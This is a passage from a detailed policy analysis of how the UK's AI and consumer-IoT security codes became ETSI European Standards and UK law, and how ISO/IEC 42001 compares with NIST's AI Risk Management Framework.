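**Definitions.** DSIT's glossary had 15 terms. ETSI kept 11, dropped four and added eight, for a total of 19. Several of the additions follow ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology. DSIT had described AI as systems for tasks that typically require human intelligence. ETSI defines an AI system as an "engineered system that generates outputs", such as forecasts or decisions, for objectives that humans set. That definition could arguably cover a conventional forecasting program that few people would call AI.

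ETSI dropped some of DSIT's definitions, including the one for "explainability", which DSIT had defined as a system's ability to give people understandable insights into how it makes decisions. Developers "should" still make it easy for people to assess outputs, for example by making them "explainable or interpretable", but developers now have more freedom to decide what those words mean. The practical loss is small because the provision is only a recommendation.

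ETSI also dropped the definition of an inference attack, in which someone extracts sensitive information by studying a model's outputs. The standard defines "inference" as logical reasoning. Threat modelling "should" still cover one type of inference attack, membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.

ETSI also used ISO/IEC 22989 to organise the AI lifecycle. DSIT had found that international frameworks did not divide the lifecycle consistently, so it chose five phases of its own. ETSI kept these and matched them to ISO/IEC's stages. This lets a company that already uses the international terms fit the new provisions into its existing processes, but it adds no duties.

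The most important change between the Technical Specification and the European Standard was to the sources listed at the start of each principle. The specification had 21 "normative references", which it described as "necessary for the application of the present document". They included ISO/IEC 27001, the main standard for managing information security, but also corporate publications from Google, Cisco and Amazon, an Nvidia software toolkit, and a draft of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks from its models.

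Taken literally, the specification could not be applied without all 21 of these documents. But none of its provisions required anyone to follow them, and many of the documents were not written as requirements that an auditor could check. In the European Standard, ETSI moved all 21 to the informative references, which are not required for conformity. This removed the ambiguity, and it also means that a company can meet the standard without following OpenAI's framework, one of the few documents on the list about frontier safety.

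### Why so little changed

The most obvious explanation is that DSIT had already written the code in standards language and dealt with the main disputes during its consultation. ETSI's members did not restore the recommendation on red teaming or the requirement for non-AI safeguards on outputs, and they did not weaken the recommendation to use independent testers. Apart from widening the definition of operators, the committee mostly made the edits a European publisher would need to make to a finished UK document.

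This explains why the committee could accept the text quickly, but not why it left vague provisions unchanged. For example, developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate" protection and identify "appropriate" measures to secure their models and data. These provisions are worded as requirements but give an auditor no clear test. A committee with time and interest could have tightened them.

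A short timetable might explain some of this, since 74 days is not long for a committee to review 72 provisions. However, the committee finished early, and almost five months then passed before the national vote opened. During that time ETSI revised the references, introduction and scope but left the provisions unchanged.

There is better evidence for light scrutiny, because several obvious mistakes survived both approvals:

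- The definition of end-users still refers to what "the voluntary Code" expects of developers, although the document is no longer a voluntary code.
- "Affected entities" are individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems. DSIT probably meant "indirectly affected".
- End-users, who include consumers, "shall" protect sensitive data such as training data. Consumers will hardly ever have access to a model's training data, and they have no reason to claim conformity.
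- A developer that shares ownership of a model "shall" also "securely dispose" of it, even though the developer may still be using it.
- The two cross-references that the committee added still point to the wrong clauses.

Close reading by many national experts would probably have caught at least one of these problems, because a requirement that nobody can sensibly follow is more than a typing error, though some readers may have noticed the problems and thought them harmless. ETSI's long list of contributors to the standard includes the members of its own committee, DSIT, the NCSC, companies, academics, other governments, and experts from CEN-CENELEC and ISO/IEC. ETSI's article does not give the number of comments or identify who asked for changes, so it is possible that few of the contributors read the draft carefully.

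Companies also had little reason to fight over the wording. EN 304 223 is voluntary, and following it does not give a product access to the EU market. According to slides by the committee's chair (Cadzow, 2025, *Polish presidency AI workshop*), the Commission had not invited ETSI to write standards for the AI Act. A company that disliked a provision could choose not to adopt the standard, which costs less than sending experts to meetings.

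These explanations are compatible, but the timetable is the weakest. DSIT had already drafted and consulted on the code, so ETSI's members had little they needed to renegotiate. They also left in wording that did need work, which low stakes and light scrutiny explain better. The UK code's passage is therefore weak evidence that a code with legal or commercial consequences would also get through intact.

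### Where the detail went

The provisions take up six pages of the European Standard, and ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), Technical Report TR 104 128, has 54 pages of examples of how to meet them. The report began as the implementation guide that DSIT commissioned from Sotiropoulos. According to the NCSC's slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, DSIT, the NCSC and the ICO reviewed the guide before the UK submitted it to ETSI for further expert review.

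For each provision, the guide describes the related threats and suggests measures for four cases: an organisation that builds a chatbot on another company's model, a software company that trains a fraud detector, a technology company that sells access to its own large language model, and a small organisation that develops an open-access model.

Provision 9.2.1 of the UK code, on independent testers, shows how the documents divide the work.

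| Document | What it contains on independent testers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UK code, provision 9.2.1 | Operators and developers "should" use independent testers with relevant technical skills | Recommendation in a voluntary code |
| EN 304 223, provision 5.2.5-2.1 | The same sentence | Recommendation in a European Standard |
| TR 104 128, clause 6.9.3 | Suggested testers and topics for each of the four cases | Guidance only |
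| TS 104 216 | Intended to cover assessment against the European Standard | No published text found |

Neither the code nor the standard defines "independent". A company could hire an outside firm, or use a separate team of its own employees and argue that they were independent of the developers. The two documents also set no minimum amount of testing, no required qualification and no rule on what happens if the testers find a serious flaw.

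The guide is more specific. For a chatbot, ETSI suggests "external accredited" penetration testers, specialists who try to break into a system with its owner's permission. They should cover a well-known list of the ten main security risks for applications built on language models. For a fraud detector, testers should also try attacks that apply to other kinds of machine learning. The seller of a large language model should hire "reputable red team testers" to attack the model itself. The small developer can ask volunteers from its open-source community to help, and hire outside experts if it can afford them.

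These suggestions fill in much of what the provision leaves open. They favour outside testers over employees, match testers' skills to the system and allow for small budgets. They also bring back red teaming, which DSIT had cut from the code, for the kind of company most likely to develop a frontier model. But a company can ignore all of them, have its own staff test the system for an afternoon and still claim conformity. ETSI says organisations can meet the provisions with solutions that aren't in the guide.

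One sentence in the guide would make the recommendations firmer. It says that organisations follow them "unless they are not appropriate", for example because of the type of model they use. On that reading, a company would need a reason connected to its system to skip independent testing, and cost or preference might not be enough. But the sentence appears only in a Technical Report, so an auditor could not rely on it to refuse a finding of conformity.

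ETSI also uses the guide to explain the word "regularly", which replaced DSIT's six-month limit for reviewing staff training. The word can mean anything from continuously, where risks are high, to once a year, where they are low. This is sensible advice, but it lets each company judge its own risk and so set its own interval.

The guide does not always match the text it explains. ETSI quotes the staff training provision as requiring companies to update the content "where necessary", but those words are not in the specification or the European Standard. It also quotes the main testing requirement as covering everything that developers release, whereas the provision covers releases to operators or end-users. The published standard takes precedence in an audit, but a company that works only from the guide could follow the wrong version.

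The guide does not cover misuse of AI, though ETSI notes that some of the security measures, including limits on how fast people can send requests, monitoring and human oversight, could still reduce it. The guide advises sellers of large language models to test for jailbreaking, in which users get a model to ignore its restrictions, but the standard contains no requirement about which dangerous abilities a frontier developer's safeguards should restrain.

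### The missing pass criteria

TR 104 128 suggests measures, but auditors also need a way to judge whether a company has done enough. ETSI excluded verifying conformity from the guide's scope, though it expected the guide to help people design test plans. It gave the task to another document, TS 104 216, *Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)*. In the introduction to the European Standard, ETSI describes TS 104 216 in the present tense as providing guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems.

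In January 2026, however, *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, an article by the UK technology trade association techUK, described the assessment document, TS 104 216, as "currently in development". ETSI does not appear to have published it since, so it is not yet clear whether it will contain pass criteria.

Pass criteria would matter most for the 49 "shall" provisions. One of these requires developers to have everything they release tested as part of a security assessment. For the seller of a large language model, the guide suggests testing for resistance to attack, memorised training data and jailbreaking, among other things. It doesn't specify how many attacks to try or how many may succeed, so two auditors could reach opposite findings that are both consistent with the text.

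Criteria for independent testers would have less effect. TS 104 216 could define independence and relevant skills, which would make claims easier to compare. But the European Standard would still only recommend using such testers. To make it compulsory, ETSI would have to amend the standard and put it to another national vote.

The missing document, TS 104 216, is a Technical Specification, which needs no national vote. If it does set thresholds, the committee will have decided how demanding the standard is in practice after the national bodies have voted on its general duties. Depending on where it is set, a threshold could make a provision such as the duty to withstand attacks hard or easy to meet without changing its wording.

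EN 304 223 lists TS 104 216 only as an informative reference, so a company can claim conformity without using its assessment method unless a customer, a certification scheme or a law requires it. Publishing TS 104 216 would not by itself ensure that every auditor applies the same criteria for a pass.

### The UK's own code and the evidence of use

DSIT promised to update its code and guide to mirror ETSI's versions. In January 2026 techUK expected the update to the code "soon", but on 19 May 2026 the government's web page still showed no changes since 31 January 2025.

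The delay makes little difference to most organisations, because a company that meets the UK provisions has done nearly everything the European Standard requires. It could matter to a maintenance contractor, which may count as an operator under ETSI's definition but not under DSIT's. The UK code also lacks the standard's links to the AI Act and the ISO/IEC lifecycle, but it includes scope examples and a reference to the Software Code of Practice that the standard omits.

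There is little public evidence that organisations use either document. National adoption is a poor measure of use because it is compulsory, whether or not any company wants the standard. ETSI's mappings to foreign guidance make the standard easier to use abroad but do not show that anyone is using it. ETSI's 2026 article predicts lower compliance costs and wider adoption, but it does not name a company that has adopted the standard or give certification figures.

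The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's workshop report, which predates the European Standard, describes low awareness of AI security risks. It also warns that even year-old risk assessments may be out of date, and calls for regular updates to the code. The provisions in EN 304 223 are still essentially those that DSIT published in January 2025.

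## The earlier case of connected consumer devices, from code to law

The UK had taken a security code to ETSI once before, and part of that code is now law. The code covers consumer products that connect to the internet, such as baby monitors, smart speakers and door locks, known together as the consumer Internet of Things (IoT). Going from code to law took five and a half years. ETSI's European Standard for these products had 68 provisions, and UK law refers to only four of them.

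### From 13 guidelines to 68 provisions

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published its *Code of Practice for consumer IoT security* (2018) on 14 October 2018. The code had 13 guidelines, many of which combined several duties. The guideline on software updates, for example, covered secure updating, timeliness, support periods, notices to consumers and devices that cannot be updated.

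Four months later ETSI published the code's content as a Technical Specification, TS 103 645, and in June 2020 as a European Standard, EN 303 645.

| Date | Document | Provisions | Requirements | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | UK code | 13 guidelines | 6 contain a "shall" | 7 use only "should" |
| February 2019 | TS 103 645, first version | 37 | 10 | 27 |
| June 2020 | EN 303 645 | 68 | 33 | 35 |
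| January 2024 | TS 103 645, third version | 78 | 36 | 42 |
| April 2024 | UK regulations in force | 3 duties | 3 | 0 |

ETSI's first version, *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2019), mainly split the guidelines into separate numbered provisions. It kept most of the wording and nearly all the verbs. One exception was the duty to process personal data lawfully, which ETSI turned into explanatory text.

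The larger changes came in the second round. ETSI (2020) more than tripled the number of requirements, partly by adding provisions and partly by changing "should" to "shall". The table follows some of the provisions from the code into UK law.

| Subject | UK code, 2018 | TS 103 645, 2019 | EN 303 645, 2020 | UK law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting security flaws | Shall provide a public point of contact | Same | Shall also publish timelines for replies | Must publish a contact and timelines |
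| Acting on reported flaws | Should do so in a timely manner | Same | Same | No duty |
| Support period | Shall publish the minimum period and the reasons for its length | Same, if the software is updateable | Shall publish the period; the reasons are gone | Must publish the period and not shorten it |
| Timeliness of updates | Shall be timely | Same, if the software is updateable | Security updates shall be timely | No duty |
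| Unused network ports | Should be closed | Same | Unused interfaces shall be disabled | No duty |
| Checking software at start-up | Should use secure boot | Should use secure boot based on a hardware root of trust | Should use secure boot; the hardware is only an example | No duty |
| Deleting personal data | Should be easy | Same | Shall be simple on the device; should be simple on linked services | No duty |

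Most of these changes strengthened the provisions. The change on support periods is a small exception that helps makers, who no longer have to explain why they will stop updating a product after two years. For secure boot, which checks that nobody has tampered with a device's software, ETSI first named a particular kind of hardware and then removed the reference. This fits standards writers' preference for specifying a result and leaving the design open.

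ETSI also added provision 4-1, which says a maker "shall" record a justification for every recommendation its device does not fulfil. A maker can still leave out secure boot, but an auditor can ask for the written reason and refuse a finding of conformity if there isn't one. EN 304 223, the AI standard, has no numbered provision like this, so a company can ignore its 23 recommendations without recording why.

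National bodies had two chances to examine the device standard, an enquiry from 26 November 2019 to 24 February 2020 and a vote from 20 April to 19 June 2020. The committee therefore had about eight weeks between the two to revise the text in response to comments. For the AI standard, ETSI combined the two steps and left no such gap.

The next revision was more modest. ETSI (2024) described its aim as improving "applicability and testability". Judging by the numbering, six of the ten extra provisions came from splitting existing ones. The other four were a recommendation on passwords and three provisions on personal data. No recommendation became a requirement, but in the introduction to the current European Standard, *CYBER; Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), ETSI expects future revisions to mandate provisions that are now recommendations, as products become more secure.

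### Why only three duties became law

The UK Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022* (PSTI Act) gave ministers the power to set security requirements for connected products. They used it in the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023), which took effect on 29 April 2024. Manufacturers must avoid universal default passwords and publish both how to report security flaws and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates.

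These duties come from the first three guidelines in the 2018 code. The department put them first because it expected them to bring "the largest security benefits in the short term". It did not say it chose them because they were cheap or easy to check.

Ease of checking seems to explain which parts of those guidelines became law. The code said that updates "shall be timely", which was already worded as a requirement, and that companies should act on reported flaws in a timely manner. The regulations include neither provision. Whether an update is timely depends on the flaw, the device and the other companies involved, so an inspector would have to judge each case. To check the duties to publish information, an inspector only has to look for a contact address, a set of timelines and an end date.

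Publishing a support period probably also costs makers very little, whereas a duty to provide updates for a given number of years would commit them to paying engineers. The regulations set no minimum period, so a maker could lawfully promise a few months, but it could not shorten the period later. A maker that advertises the product for sale on its own website must also show the support period as prominently as the product's main characteristics.

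Some cheap, easily checked provisions still did not become law. EN 303 645 forbids hard-coded passwords and similar secrets in a device's source code, and requires the model name to be clearly recognisable. Neither requirement became law, though an inspector could check the second in seconds. The best explanation is that the government began with the three guidelines it had ranked highest and then kept the parts it could enforce without much argument.

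The other provisions remain voluntary in the UK, though the PSTI Act lets ministers make more of them law through new regulations, without another Act.

The regulations exempt desktop and laptop computers unless the maker designed them exclusively for children under 14. They also exempt medical devices, smart meters, vehicles and electric car chargers, several of which have their own security or safety rules.

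Using the ETSI standard is voluntary, but the regulations treat a maker as complying if it meets the corresponding provisions: 5.1-1 and, where relevant, 5.1-2 for passwords, 5.2-1 for reporting flaws, and 5.3-13 for support periods. This works much like the EU's presumption of conformity. For reporting flaws, a maker can use parts of the international standard ISO/IEC 29147 instead.

Since 2025 the regulations have also accepted certain security labels from Japan and Singapore. Recognition of the Singapore label took effect on 1 January 2026, under an agreement described in *Singapore signs MoU with the United Kingdom on cooperation on mutual recognition* (2025), from Singapore's cyber security agency (CSA). In return, products that comply with the UK law can use a simplified application for Singapore's lowest label.

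A law that cites a specific version of a standard can fall behind it. The regulations specify the June 2020 version of EN 303 645. ETSI adopted a new version in September 2024, and national bodies had until 30 June 2025 to withdraw conflicting standards. When ministers amended the regulations in 2025 to add the foreign labels, they kept the reference to the old version. This gives manufacturers a stable target, but ETSI's improvements will have no legal effect until ministers update the reference.

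### One rule, seven versions

The ban on universal default passwords addresses the practice of shipping many devices with the same login, such as "admin, admin", which buyers often did not change. An attacker who knew one password could take over thousands of devices and use them to attack others.

| Document | The rule on passwords | Change |
|---|---|---|
| UK code, 2018 | Shall be "unique and not resettable to any universal factory default value" | Starting point |
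| TS 103 645, 2019 | Same duty, with "shall" repeated before "not be resettable" | Kept |
| EN 303 645, 2020 | Outside the factory default state, shall be "unique per device or defined by the user" | Generalised, with a new rule on guessable passwords |
| TS 103 645, 2024 | Same, and expressly covers logins between machines | Clarified |
| UK regulations, in force 2024 | Must be unique per product or defined by the user; bans specific weak methods | Hardened |
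| EN 18031, 2024 | Adds decision steps and assessment criteria | Hardened, but cited with a restriction |
| Cyber Resilience Act, 2024 | Requires a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access | Generalised |

Read literally, the 2018 wording required every password to be unique, which no maker can guarantee once users choose their own. The 2020 version solved this by accepting passwords that users define. It also exempted devices in the factory default state, meaning after assembly or a full reset. A camera can therefore leave the factory with a common password, provided the owner has to replace it during set-up.

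The revised rule allows a reset to return a device to a universal password, which the 2018 code had forbidden. This matters little if the device cannot operate normally until someone sets a new password. The rule also allows users to choose "12345", and neither the standard's main password provision nor the UK law sets a minimum strength for passwords that users set.

ETSI closed another gap at the same time. Passwords can be unique and still easy to guess, for example if a maker numbers them "password1", "password2" and so on. Provision 5.1-2 therefore requires makers to generate pre-installed passwords in a way that reduces the risk of automated attacks. Examples of bad practice, including counters and passwords based on a device's network address, appeared only in the explanatory text.

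The UK regulations turned similar examples into binding prohibitions. Passwords that are unique per product must not use incremental counters or derive from publicly available information. They also must not derive from serial numbers, unless the maker uses an accepted method of encryption or keyed hashing. Material that an ETSI auditor could treat only as an illustration became law, whereas the opposite happened to much of the detail in the UK's AI code.

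Even this rule requires some judgement. The regulations also ban passwords that are otherwise guessable "in a manner unacceptable as part of good industry practice", and define good practice by what a skilled cryptographer would be expected to do. Experts could disagree about borderline cases, but these will probably be few because the most common offence is a shared password.

A more serious weakness is that the rule applies only to devices that use passwords, so a camera that lets anyone connect without one would not breach the UK password duty. Provision 5.5-5 of EN 303 645 partly addresses this by requiring a login before anyone can make security-relevant changes over a network, but UK law does not refer to that provision.

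### Why the EU asked for another standard

The EU's route to binding rules began with the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers most products that use Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile networks. In 2022 the EU activated three of the directive's requirements for certain connected products, covering network protection, personal data and privacy, and fraud prevention. These requirements have applied since 1 August 2025.

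EN 303 645 did not become the harmonised standard for these requirements, although it was an obvious candidate. The Estonian national standards body's catalogue entry for the 2020 version lists "None" under directives and regulations (EVS, 2020). The ETSI committee had written the standard before the EU activated the requirements, and the Commission had not asked for a standard to meet them.

Its contents were also a poor fit for the directive. EN 303 645 covers consumer devices, whereas the directive's network requirement applies to internet-connected radio equipment more generally. More than half of the standard's provisions were recommendations, and a product that follows only the requirements might not meet everything in the law. The standard also had no test method of its own, and the separate assessment document, TS 103 701, was still under development when ETSI published the standard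 in 2020.

ETSI later completed that document. It supplies test cases for the standard's provisions, according to *Consumer IoT*, a page from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. But ETSI warned in 2024 that some ways of meeting the requirements could make it "very difficult, or even impossible" to demonstrate compliance in certain test regimes. It expects other standards to add "fully testable" requirements for specific devices.

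The Commission instead asked CEN and CENELEC for new standards, and in 2024 they published the EN 18031 series, with one part for each of the three legal requirements. The series covers many of the same subjects as EN 303 645, including authentication, updates, secure storage and communication, but gives makers and assessors much more detail.

EN 18031 sets out a decision tree for each security mechanism. The maker first determines whether the device needs the mechanism, for example because someone can reach the device's settings over a network. The maker then checks for permitted exceptions, such as for a device that only works in a physically protected place, and documents the reasons. If the mechanism is necessary, the maker also assesses whether it is suitable.

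Under the assessment criteria, the assessor then reviews the documents, checks whether they cover everything on the device, and tests whether the mechanisms work as described. Each assessment ends in a pass, a fail or a finding that the requirement does not apply. This is a clear improvement on a bare "shall" requirement, although the assessor still has to judge matters such as whether a mechanism follows best practice.

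The Commission cited all three parts in the Official Journal in January 2025, but with restrictions. The password restriction concerns clauses that could let a user choose not to set or use any password. If a device allows this, following the standard does not give the maker a presumption of conformity with the requirement concerned. In the Commission's view, a rule about good passwords did not give enough protection if the user could do without one. The restriction addresses a weakness that remains in the UK law.

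The Commission also restricted the provisions on parental access controls for toys and childcare products, and those on secure updates for equipment that handles money. It excluded the rationale and guidance sections from the presumption. The restrictions left the text of EN 18031 intact, and a maker can still follow every clause. But a maker whose product falls within a restriction generally has to bring in an outside assessment body, which takes time and money.

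The European Commission had intervened before, in a decision on radio standards. It objected that three of them went beyond the purpose of a harmonised standard by including tolerances for the set-up. Even after a committee agrees on a text, the Commission can decide that part of it is too weak, or goes too far, to carry legal weight.

### The Cyber Resilience Act starts again

The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, extends security duties to software as well as devices. It is stricter than the UK regime in some respects. UK law requires makers to state how long they will provide security updates, while the Act generally requires them to provide updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. The Act also requires makers to deal with vulnerabilities, not only to publish a way to report them. As adopted, its main duties apply from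 December 2027.

The Act leaves the technical detail to new standards, which the European Commission requested in February 2025 from all three European standards organisations, including ETSI. The first, published on 18 November 2026, sets out general principles for managing security from design to decommissioning. More than 30 others are in preparation, and those for particular product types will contain the detailed requirements.

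The first standard helps a company organise its work, but it describes a general process and does not specify which passwords are acceptable on a smart lock. The product standards will probably determine that. The EU has therefore moved from a specific rule to a broad legal duty, and its standards bodies now have to make that duty specific again. The Commission could also attach restrictions when it cites the new standards, as it did with EN 18031.

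### What is known about compliance

Under the UK law, a manufacturer must provide a statement of compliance with each product it sells and keep a copy for ten years or the length of the support period, whichever is longer. The Office for Product Safety and Standards, which enforces the law, can inspect these statements. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

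Makers issue the statement themselves, though, so the number of statements would not show how many products comply. The government must publish its first review of the regulations by April 2029, within five years of their taking effect. Until then, the law is better evidence that a code can become enforceable than that devices have become more secure.

The ETSI documents are of little help with this question. In its 2024 specification, ETSI still described the organised handling of security flaw reports as "currently not well-established" in the industry. But it cited the same IoT Security Foundation study it had used in 2020, so the description is not evidence of how makers responded to the UK law.

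There is better evidence that other governments have adopted the approach. *UK setting global benchmark on cyber standards boosting growth and protecting consumers*, a UK government announcement, reports that a growing number of countries use EN 303 645 to inform their own rules. The UK and at least eight other countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, have also launched a joint labelling initiative. The code has achieved much of the international reach the UK later sought for its AI code, although government support for a standard does not show that products meet it.

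### How far the comparison with AI goes

DSIT counts the device law among its achievements and cited it as a precedent when it proposed the AI code. But another department wrote the 2018 device code, and DSIT took over the work after being created in 2023. Both codes took the same route through ETSI.

ETSI rewrote the device code and made it stricter between 2019 and 2020, while EN 304 223 kept the AI code's provisions almost unchanged. This may be partly because the AI code was already more detailed when it reached ETSI. Still, the device standard shows that ETSI's members can turn recommendations into requirements, and the AI standard has not yet had a second round of revision like that.

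If the UK legislated on AI in the same way, it would most likely impose duties to publish information, such as a process for reporting vulnerabilities or the hashes of released model components. An inspector could check compliance without running a model. These duties would be useful, but they would not cover most of what people want to know about an AI system's security, just as the device law does not cover whether a maker fixes flaws in its products.

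The comparison with connected devices is weakest for provisions about how an AI system behaves. Two cameras of the same model with the same software generate and check passwords in the same way, so a laboratory can test a few units and draw conclusions about the rest. An AI model can respond safely to one prompt and fail on a slightly different one. Its developer may also change the model, its instructions or its connections to other software many times after release, so a test result can become out of date while customers are still using the same product.

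The level of threat is different too. EN 303 645 protects against "elementary attacks on fundamental design weaknesses" and does not focus on prolonged or sophisticated attacks, but skilled and persistent attackers are a central concern for a company whose model weights are worth stealing. A rule as simple as the ban on shared passwords would not show whether the company's defences could stop them.

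## How ISO/IEC turns national frameworks into general management duties

The UK's two codes became product standards, and most of their provisions cover what a company should do to a device or an AI system. ISO/IEC 42001, the main ISO/IEC standard on managing AI, is a management-system standard. It sets rules for how an organisation runs its processes and doesn't specify how any given product must perform. The closest US document is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. The two documents overlap a great deal, but there is little evidence that text from the AI RMF went into ISO/IEC 42001.

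### Four years from proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC standard starts as a proposal for new work, and the national bodies on the relevant committee vote on whether to accept it. If they accept it, a working group writes one or more working drafts. The committee then sends its members a committee draft for comment and revises it. All national bodies vote on the next version, the Draft International Standard, and some also consult the public. After any further revision, members vote on a final draft.

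ISO/IEC 27090, a new standard on security threats to AI systems, took about four years to pass through these stages. Work began in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on ISO27001security, a website for security practitioners. The later dates come from catalogue entries for the ISO/IEC drafts and from *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025), a listing by DIN, the German standards body.

| Stage | Date for ISO/IEC 27090 |
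|---|---|
| Work begins | 2022 |
| Vote on the committee draft closes | 21 March 2024 |
| Draft International Standard appears in Germany | April 2025 |
| German public enquiry closes | 9 July 2025 |
| Text reaches the final-draft stage | 12 March 2026 |
| Publication | 14 October 2026 |

In the two years between the committee vote and the final draft, the UK published its draft AI code, consulted on it, issued the final version and obtained both of ETSI's approvals for it.

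ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a practitioner blog post written while the standard was still a final draft, notes that the project began the year ChatGPT appeared. A committee on such a long timetable has good reason to write in general terms, because a test named in the first working draft may be obsolete by publication.

### One template for every subject

ISO's management-system standards share the same clause numbers, clause titles and core text, whether they cover quality, information security or AI. The seven main clauses cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. Because the shared text has to apply to any kind of organisation, it cannot specify much about AI models. The shared text is probably also why ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard, requires every company to determine whether climate change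 is relevant to it. India has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

The invented provision used earlier, "Developers shall test each model for poisoned training data before release", shows what the template does to a specific duty. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company instead goes through these steps:

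1. It sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.
2. It assesses its AI risks, including the consequences for individuals and societies, and compares them with those criteria.
3. It decides how to treat the risks, works out which controls (risk-reducing measures) it needs, and checks its choice against a list of 38 in Annex A.
4. It justifies in a "statement of applicability" which controls it has included or left out, and designated managers approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.
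5. It carries out the plan, checks whether the measures work, audits itself and corrects failures.

The third step may or may not lead a company to test for poisoned data. A bank that trains a fraud detector on its own records could conclude that poisoning is unlikely and skip the test, while a developer that trains on public web pages would find skipping it harder to defend. The standard mentions data poisoning only in guidance and in a list of risk sources, so an auditor who objected to a missing test would have to argue from the company's own risk assessment.

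ISO/IEC also left the design of these processes open. According to the introduction, the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and companies can combine existing frameworks, other standards and their own experience.

The controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 use "shall", but the annex does not require companies to use them all, so each control binds only the companies that select it. A company that leaves one out must write down why, and it is enough that its own risk assessment found the control unnecessary. ETSI's standard for connected devices has a similar rule, but only for recommendations, not for provisions that use "shall".

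Of the 38 controls, 25 require the company to document something, such as its data sources or the results of an impact assessment. None specifies a test or a threshold for how a model must behave. A few apply more directly to the system. For example, data must meet quality requirements, and the company must ensure that a system is used as intended. But the company generally writes the quality requirements itself, and the developer's documentation defines the intended use. The logging control is an exception, because it calls for event logs at least while the system is in use.

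Annex B repeats the controls with "should" and adds 25 pages of suggestions. It is formally normative, but companies only have to consider its guidance and need not justify ignoring it. One control in Annex B, on preparing data, still uses "shall", and the definition of the statement of applicability refers readers to the wrong term. These mistakes got through ISO/IEC's longer process, so the more serious mistakes in EN 304 223 are somewhat weaker evidence of light scrutiny.

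### Who borrowed from whom

NIST's website hosts several crosswalks, tables that pair parts of the AI RMF with parts of other documents. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* credits Microsoft with the crosswalk for ISO/IEC 42001 and INCITS/AI, a US standards committee, with the current one for ISO/IEC 23894, which covers AI risk management. NIST checks that the crosswalks describe the AI RMF accurately, but listing one does not imply that either of the paired documents fully covers the other.

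The AI RMF lists 72 outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. In the crosswalk on NIST's site, Microsoft found at least one match in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 for every outcome. Many matches are only to the guidance in Annex B, and some are loose. For example, one outcome is that evaluations involving people meet the rules that protect human subjects. Its only match is the guidance on verification and validation, which does not mention human subjects. The crosswalk is useful to a company that already follows one document and wants to adopt the other, but a match shows only that both documents address the same topic.

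The dates suggest that ISO/IEC 23894 was not derived from the AI RMF. NIST released version 1.0 of its framework on 26 January 2023. NIST's draft *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), which has the same date, already describes the ISO/IEC text as a final draft, a stage too late for technical changes. Earlier drafts of the NIST framework could have influenced the ISO/IEC committee, but nothing in the crosswalks shows that they did.

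The origins of ISO/IEC 23894 can be explained without reference to NIST. According to the INCITS/AI crosswalk on NIST's site, its structure mirrors ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to risk management. European bodies adopted the text in 2024, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), but it is still guidance and sets no requirements for an auditor to certify against.

ISO/IEC 42001 came out later, on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023), so its writers could have drawn on the finished AI RMF. They did consult it, because the bibliography records a visit to NIST's website on 17 April 2023. But the standard cites the framework only once, in an informative note that refers readers to it for a description of how different roles relate to the AI lifecycle.

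There is better evidence that the borrowing ran the other way, from ISO to NIST. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, cites ISO 31000 for its definition of risk management and another ISO guide for its definition of residual risk. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* adapts its definition of an AI system from an OECD recommendation and from ISO/IEC 22989, the terminology standard that ETSI also used. In *AI Risk Management*, an interview published by the law firm Wiley, NIST's Elham Tabassi said the agency had aligned the framework with ISO's work, including its risk management guidance.

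Much of the resemblance therefore comes from common sources. NIST's site has a crosswalk for two other standards, ISO/IEC 5338 on the AI lifecycle and ISO/IEC 5339 on AI applications. It says that their writers and NIST worked independently, with shared foundations in ISO/IEC 22989. Documents with a common vocabulary can still differ significantly. NIST includes "safe" among its characteristics of trustworthy AI, but the crosswalk identifies no counterpart in ISO/IEC 5339's discussion of trustworthiness.

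No one has shown that ISO/IEC 42001 took any provision from the AI RMF, so differences between the two do not show that ISO/IEC weakened or dropped anything. The AI RMF was also general to begin with. NIST does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and it tells organisations to define a reasonable level where no established guidelines exist.

### Deciding not to release a model

The two documents differ most on when a company should hold a system back. NIST's chapter on risk states that where risks are unacceptable, for example because "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the company can manage them. This is a recommendation in a voluntary framework, but it does describe a situation in which a company should stop.

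| Question | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| What should testing show? | The system is safe, its remaining risk is within the company's tolerance, and it can fail safely (Measure 2.6) | The company shall define and document its testing measures and the criteria for using them (control A.6.2.4) |
| Who sets the acceptable level of risk? | The company, unless laws or established guidelines do | The company, taking account of applicable requirements (clause 6.1.1) |
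| How does a system get released? | Someone determines whether development or deployment should proceed (Manage 1.1) | The company shall ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met first (A.6.2.5), and designated managers accept the remaining risk (6.1.3) |
| When should work stop? | When risks are unacceptable, including catastrophic ones | No requirement to stop |
| What can an auditor check? | Nothing, because the framework sets no requirements | Risk criteria, test criteria, deployment plan, approvals and internal audits |

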